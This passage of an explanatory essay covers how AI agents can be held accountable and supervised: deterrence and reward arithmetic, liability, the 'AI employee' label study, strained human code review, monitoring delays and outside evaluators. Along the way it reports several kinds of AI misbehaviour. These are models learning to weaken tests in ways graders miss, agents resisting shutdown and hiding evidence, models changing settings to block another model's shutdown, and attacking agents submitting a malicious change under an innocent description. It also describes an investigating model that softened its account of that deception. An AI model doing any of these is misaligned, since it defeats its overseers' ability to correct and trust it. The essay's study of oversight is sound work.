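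Agents are also easier to test than employees. An employer who gives a clerk the same trick invoice twice learns little the second time, because the clerk remembers it. An agent in a new session won't remember it unless someone has saved notes from the earlier one. Suppose the engineer suspects that the billing agent is careless with small sums. She can give it the same fault 1,000 times, half with a £5 overcharge and half with a £500 one, and change nothing else. If it fails on 50 of the small overcharges and 25 of the large ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kolt mentions a more drastic experiment, in which researchers built deceptive agents to find out whether safeguards worked on them.

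An agent's developer can also retrain it on thousands of cases like the one it got wrong and send the new version to every customer. A manager can explain to an engineer why her tests were inadequate, but has to hope that she remembers. The company with the billing fault probably rents its model and can't retrain it itself, so it has to report the problem to the developer and, in the meantime, change the agent's instructions or permissions.

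### What could stand in for the sanction

The deterrence condition, *p* × *S* > *G*, requires the expected sanction to exceed the gain from misconduct. If nothing that happens to an agent matters to it, *S* is zero, and even certain detection won't deter the agent.

During training, a loss of reward can take the place of *S*. Suppose a shortcut earns a model 10 points of reward, and the grader deducts 100 points when it detects one. If the grader detects half of all deleted tests, deleting a test earns 10 − 50, or −40 points on average, and training discourages it. But if the grader detects only one in fifty subtly weakened tests, weakening a test earns 10 − 2, or 8 points on average, and training encourages it. Training with this penalty therefore teaches the model to cheat in the way that is harder to detect.

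A heavier penalty can correct this, but only if the grader seldom penalises honest work by mistake. Let *f* be the chance that it does. Honest work then costs the model *f* × *S* on average, and the shortcut earns *G* − *p* × *S*. Honesty is the better strategy when

(*p* − *f*) × *S* > *G*

If the grader detects 2% of the weakened tests and wrongly penalises 1% of honest work, the deduction has to exceed 1,000 points. If the two rates are equal, no deduction is large enough.

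An employee who fears dismissal considers the risk when she is tempted to misbehave, while retraining changes what a model tends to do, whether or not it fears anything. This could make retraining more dependable than a threat, as long as the new tendency carries over to situations the training did not include. Retraining could work as a threat only if the agent wanted to keep its present aims, and such an agent would have a reason to hide its misconduct from the people who might retrain it.

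Shutdown raises the same difficulty. It can stop an agent that doesn't mind being stopped, but it deters only an agent that wants to continue. Kolt warns that agents designed to value their own freedom might resist being shut down. They would also have more reason to conceal a breach, since they could avoid the sanction entirely by hiding the evidence. The researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz have already seen models change system settings to prevent another model's shutdown. A company that relies on being able to stop its agents should therefore avoid making them fear shutdown.

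### Giving AI systems something to lose

Some scholars have considered giving AI systems interests that the law could affect. Oliver discusses making AI programs legal persons with their own assets, from which they could pay damages. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They mean future systems that make long-term plans to pursue their own goals, which may conflict with human goals. They argue that, by default, humans and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Trade could change this, because a system that could make agreements and keep its earnings would lose future income if it started a conflict. In a conflict,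 humans would also lose the benefits of trading with it.

Oliver objects that an agent with its own money has a conflict of interest with its principal. The objection only partly answers this proposal, because it applies to a machine that has no interests until somebody supplies them. Salib and Goldstein assume that the machine already has its own goals, so the conflict exists whether or not the law recognises it. Their proposal could make sense for those systems and still be a bad idea for a billing agent.

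There are also practical objections to the sanction. An agent that owns £1,000 can lose no more than that, however much harm it does, and a one-in-ten chance of detection reduces the expected loss to £100. It is also unclear which of a hundred copies would own the money, or why losing it would deter a copy that will soon stop running. Property could give a badly behaved system the means to do more damage. Kolt also reports a common worry among legal scholars that treating AI agents as independent legal entities would let the people behind them escape responsibility.

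### Holding people liable

Kolt's own proposals aim mainly at those people. He organises them around three principles, which he calls inclusivity, visibility and liability.

Inclusivity means that agents should serve interests beyond those of a single user. An agent that runs an online shop could be perfectly loyal to its owner and still charge some customers unfairly or buy goods that damage the environment. Kolt does not settle whose interests should count, or how an agent should weigh them when they conflict. He also raises the case of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating a price when the same company developed and runs both.

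Visibility means people can find out what agents are doing. Kolt discusses proposals to track agents continuously, log their actions, and use identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an activity. Other researchers want outside auditors to have access to the models themselves, including their code and training data.

Liability is harder to assign, because several companies may have contributed to the harm. Under ordinary agency law, principals are less likely to be liable for an agent's wrongs when they have little control over the agent. Oliver warns that applying the same rule to AI would reward companies for not controlling their agents. Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the billing example, the developer has the safety tests and can alter the model. The company decides whether the agent may merge changes on its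 own, and it can refund the customers.

American agency law also makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a similar rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He is less sure that liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, as it usually is, because AI agents do things that nobody foresaw. The law also expects more care from human specialists. Kolt sees a risk in applying this standard to specialised AI agents, because large developers might avoid building them for fear of liability and leave that work to smaller companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

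Unlike an agent, a company has money to lose, so the deterrence condition applies to it. Suppose a company saves £50,000 a year by letting its agent merge without review, and each year has a 5% chance of causing serious harm this way and having the harm traced to it. Liability would have to cost the company more than £1 million to outweigh the saving. If better logs made tracing twice as likely, the combined chance would rise to 10%, and anything over £500,000 would be enough. Kolt's visibility and liability therefore partly substitute for each other.

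### What the word "employee" does to managers

Sanctioning people is most useful if they act as though they are responsible. In an interview for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group says that a human must answer for a process because nobody can hire, fire or review software. Many companies nevertheless describe agents as staff. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study Kropp also worked on, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% worked in organisations whose leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% in organisations that listed AI agents on a chart of staff or workflows.

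The researchers then tested whether the description affects how carefully managers check the work. They gave managers five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex who also reported to the manager. The documents were identical in all three groups.

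Among the 813 managers in the final sample, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. The researchers did find differences among managers who had said that their own organisations already listed AI agents on a chart:

| In organisations with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, out of 100 | 44 | −7 |
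| Managers who requested further review | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's objections that were correct. It covers only the 713 managers who submitted their reviews. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests how a label might have such an effect. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet usually blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to blame Steve.

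The subgroup results are much weaker evidence than a significant average effect would have been. The researchers randomised the labels but not which organisations put agents on a chart, and those that did tended to be larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, industry and managers' daily use of AI did not produce the same pattern, but something else about these organisations could still explain the results. If managers from these organisations were as common in the final sample as in the survey, each group had only about 60 of them. The difference in the label's effect on responsibility between the two kinds of organisation is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers registered the outcomes in advance, but it is unclear from the draft whether they also registered this subgroup comparison.

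The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents alone. Some managers may have trusted ALEX-3 because of its experience, or felt less responsible because they hadn't taken part in the drafting. These details can't explain the difference between ALEX-3 and the human Alex, who had also been on the team for six months and drafted the documents alone.

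Kropp describes the requests for further review as "passing the buck", but they may have been sensible. The researchers rewarded managers for requesting it if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. In organisations with agents on the chart, managers in the tool group caught 37% of the errors on average, so asking for help was usually the right choice. In the same organisations, managers who saw the AI-employee label did a worse review, but the label made their decisions about further review match their actual performance more often.

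Much of the coverage presented the subgroup results as a general finding. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, and does not mention the average result. The Boston Consulting Group's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, does the same. In the March 2026 draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary, the drop is 16% (7 points out of 44) and applies only to the subgroup. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass), however, reports that the differences were generally insignificant.

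HCAMag describes a later version, from July 2026, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. It also gives the 16% figure and explains that the label barely affected most managers. But it claims that only the supposed human's work received careful scrutiny, whereas in the March draft managers reviewed the human's documents, on average, no more accurately than the tool's.

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, seems to give the opposite advice, recommending that companies treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. But Wiles and colleagues tested only how an agent is described, and a company could adopt all of Fuller's procedures and still refer to the agent as software. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong, and Fuller would also keep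 people responsible for oversight.

### Which lessons survive

Bonuses, references and the threat of dismissal work only if the agent cares what happens to it. Separation of duties, limited access, records the agent can't edit and reviewers assigned by the company don't require this, though they can still fail.

Only some of the benefits of auditing employees carry over to agents. Firms can audit their staff fairly rarely because an accountant who knows that an inspector may look at any entry has a reason to be careful with all of them. Kolt points out that monitoring finds problems but does not itself penalise or prevent them. An inspector who samples 2% of an agent's merges can estimate how often it goes wrong, but she will catch only about 2% of the bad merges, and her checks will not make the agent more careful with the rest. A company that audits its agents on the same schedule as its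 accountants will probably check the agents too rarely.

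## Whether people can do the supervising instead

Checking agents more often than accountants are checked requires people, whose time is limited. An agent may review its own patch too leniently, but its review could still be better than that of a tired engineer who clicks "approve" without reading. It is therefore fair to compare the agent's review with the human review a company would actually get, rather than with a careful reading of everything. Critics of human review say that agents produce too much for people to read, act too fast for them to step in, and increasingly do work that their reviewers no longer know how to do.

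### When output doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set each engineer a target of doubling the number of code changes they merged within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools to help them do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-written.

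The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check as before.

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
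| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not review fewer changes in total. If the earlier figures describe early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 changes at that time and left 11 unread. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and people reviewed about 211 of them and left about 99 unread. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show how many.

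The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written changes automatically, since these took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The lost reviews may have been catching few problems, or the damage may not have appeared yet.

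Human review has also declined in open-source projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI. By mid-2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detected AI use. The decline may partly be because the code is wordier or needs less correction. But it is harder to explain in this way why people reviewed under 30% of the changes from accounts that submit work in bulk.

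### Warnings that arrive after the merge

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how the supervision of coding agents could fail inside an AI company. They used public documents to describe a typical AI laboratory, then analysed it with methods that aviation and the nuclear industry use to identify how accidents can happen even when no single part breaks.

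One danger of relying on people is that the person who can stop an agent may learn of a bad change only after it has taken effect. OpenAI has described a review delay of about 30 minutes in monitoring its coding agents. An agent that merges 200 changes in an eight-hour day would merge about a dozen in that time. People at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries of flagged activity a week. Software can react sooner, as OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model does by pausing the session. But then a program makes the first decision and a person reviews it.

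Reviewers also usually receive the agent's explanation with its code. Carlucci and colleagues expect even a careful reader to start checking whether the code does what the explanation claims, instead of whether the explanation is right. They did not test this, but the engineer could guard against it by looking at the complaint and the code before she reads the agent's diagnosis, and so could a reviewing agent.

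Several safeguards can also weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but staff make all of them under the same pressure to get work done. Meanwhile, agents write more of the tests and documentation, so their mistakes can become part of the standard for judging later work.

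The public documents also leave some responsibilities unassigned. They name an executive who can authorise the internal use of a model before its full audit, but nobody who can restrict that use. The companies may well have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these failures happens in practice, and they used language models to suggest many of them. Their analysis is best read as a list of possible failures for an auditor with inside access to check.

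### Losing the skill to check

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill to supervise a task by doing it, and AI systems now do it for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, but these pilots had the information to catch the mistake, so the studies are evidence of misplaced trust more than of lost skill.

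In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The experiments tested how well people acquire skills, not whether they lose existing ones, so the results are most relevant to new engineers. Experienced engineers may be losing these skills too. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

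The argument applies less to checks that don't require the agent's skills. Someone who understands the price list can spot a wrong bill even if they can't read the program that produced it. For checks that do require those skills, the World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

### What supervising an agent takes

Supervision is hard even for experts who set aside time for it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

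- Knowledge: the supervisor understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the supervisor can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its results.
- Control: the supervisor can restrict its tools and data, require confirmation and forbid certain actions.
- Timely intervention: the supervisor can pause, redirect or undo the work before the damage grows.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet companies that build agents mostly provide pause buttons and confirmation prompts, which are easier to make than a usable record of what the agent has done.

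People who check an agent's work afterwards often check only the result. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

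Such an examination can take longer than the task warrants. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. To produce a one-line answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

Live monitoring adds time pressure. Another task was to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame and still produce a plausible graph. The lead researcher quickly checked such results by seeing whether the left and right legs alternated, but labels shifted by one frame would pass that check. The team studied only finished runs, so this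 example illustrates what a live monitor would have to notice but doesn't measure how often people would miss it.

Steering means setting boundaries and giving directions before the agent starts. The team argued over how detailed the instructions should be. With brief instructions, the agent had to guess at the scientific method, but detailed ones could supply so much of it that the scientists had done the hard part themselves. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones.

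This evidence comes from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh give no failure rates. In their best example, human oversight worked, because scientists who knew the method and looked at the steps found the substituted fly. But few companies will give every routine patch that much expert attention.

### The person who takes the blame

A company may respond by putting a person's name on the agent's work and changing nothing else. Passi and Singh warn that this turns the person into a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If the engineer must approve 200 patches in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. When a patch charges customers twice, the log will record her approval without recording that she had no time to read the patch.

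Wiles and colleagues' experiment suggested that calling an agent an employee might make some managers feel less responsible, but here the manager is held responsible for too much. Naming a person is useful because it gives the customer somebody to complain to, but it makes the work safer only if that person can act. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access or order a new run, and that they count supervision as part of the job. One test is whether the engineer could reject half of today's patches without getting into trouble for missing a target.

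### Investigators who needed agents

Outside investigators run short of time too. When Wijk and colleagues examined the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days at OpenAI to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI.

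The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another made up differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. For example, one of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

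They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but an investigation without AI would have been impossible in the time available. A model from another developer might have been less biased in the attackers' favor, though OpenAI would presumably have had to let that model read its confidential records.

Some checks were still manageable. To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, out of more than 70,000 messages and files.

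### What people can still do

People can decide in advance which files and tools an agent may use and how much it may spend. If software enforces these limits, they work at any speed, so people don't need to keep pace with the agent. Someone still has to review the limits from time to time, because exceptions accumulate.

Approval works best when it is rare and reserved for actions the company can't easily undo. An engineer can reverse a merged patch in minutes, but mistaken charges to customers are harder to put right. She could let most merges through without approval and instead approve each monthly billing run, after looking at the forty bills that changed most. This uses her knowledge of the business and takes an hour.

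Random sampling largely removes the problem of volume when people want to measure how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose the agent merges 1,000 patches a week and 5% are bad. The chance that a random sample of *n* patches contains at least one bad one is about 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance requires 45 patches and a 99% chance requires 90. These sample sizes would hardly change if the agent merged 100,000 patches. At ten minutes each, 45 patches take seven and a half hours to review, while reviewing all 1,000 would occupy four people for more than a week.

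The calculation assumes that the engineer recognises every bad patch she reads. The company can test this by adding 50 patches it knows are bad to her queue over several months, without telling her which they are, and removing them before they reach customers. If she catches 30, her detection rate is 60%. Each sampled patch then has only a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.6) of revealing a fault, so 45 samples give a 75% chance of finding one, and she needs 76 to get back to 90%.

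She also has to correct her results for the faults she misses. If she detects 60% of planted errors and finds faults in 3% of the patches she samples, the true rate is probably nearer 5% (3 ÷ 0.6). With only 50 planted errors, her detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, so the true rate could be between about 4% and 7%, before counting the uncertainty from the sample itself. As in the comparison of two checkers, real mistakes would make better test patches than invented ones.

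The company can also give the same 50 patches to the agent's self-check and to a second agent to find out which reviewer misses the least, instead of assuming it is the person. AI developers could run a harsher test, proposed by Chan and others and described by Bodkin and colleagues, in which they instruct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether their safeguards catch it.

Sampling will rarely find a disaster that happens once in 100,000 merges, so limits and approvals have to cover the worst outcomes. It also doesn't show whether the people in charge still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors test this by picking a piece of research and, at short notice, questioning the responsible team for perhaps ninety minutes without letting them use AI to answer. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the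 team understood it. To avoid scapegoating, Bodkin and colleagues would treat understanding as a shared duty and forbid punishing individuals. Nobody has yet tried the proposal at a leading AI company.

### Who questions the company

A company can ignore what its own checks find. If the billing company ignores them, its customers will eventually notice the wrong charges. An AI developer that uses agents to build its next model has no customers watching that work, so outsiders can judge the work only if the developer gives them access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about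 timing is sound.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month President Trump presented a voluntary White House accord under which AI companies would work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. He praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

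Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

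The parties have also disputed what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. That same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

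Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Publication can still embarrass a company, which is the kind of consequence Bovens had in mind. The release pause that Bodkin and colleagues propose would be a much stronger consequence.

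Evaluators also need to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but they say they worried that their report might discourage companies from admitting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. In Gujarat, the regulator could take the choice of auditor away from the factories because audits were already mandatory. AI companies made the September pledges voluntarily, and a company that dislikes one evaluator's findings can choose another next time.
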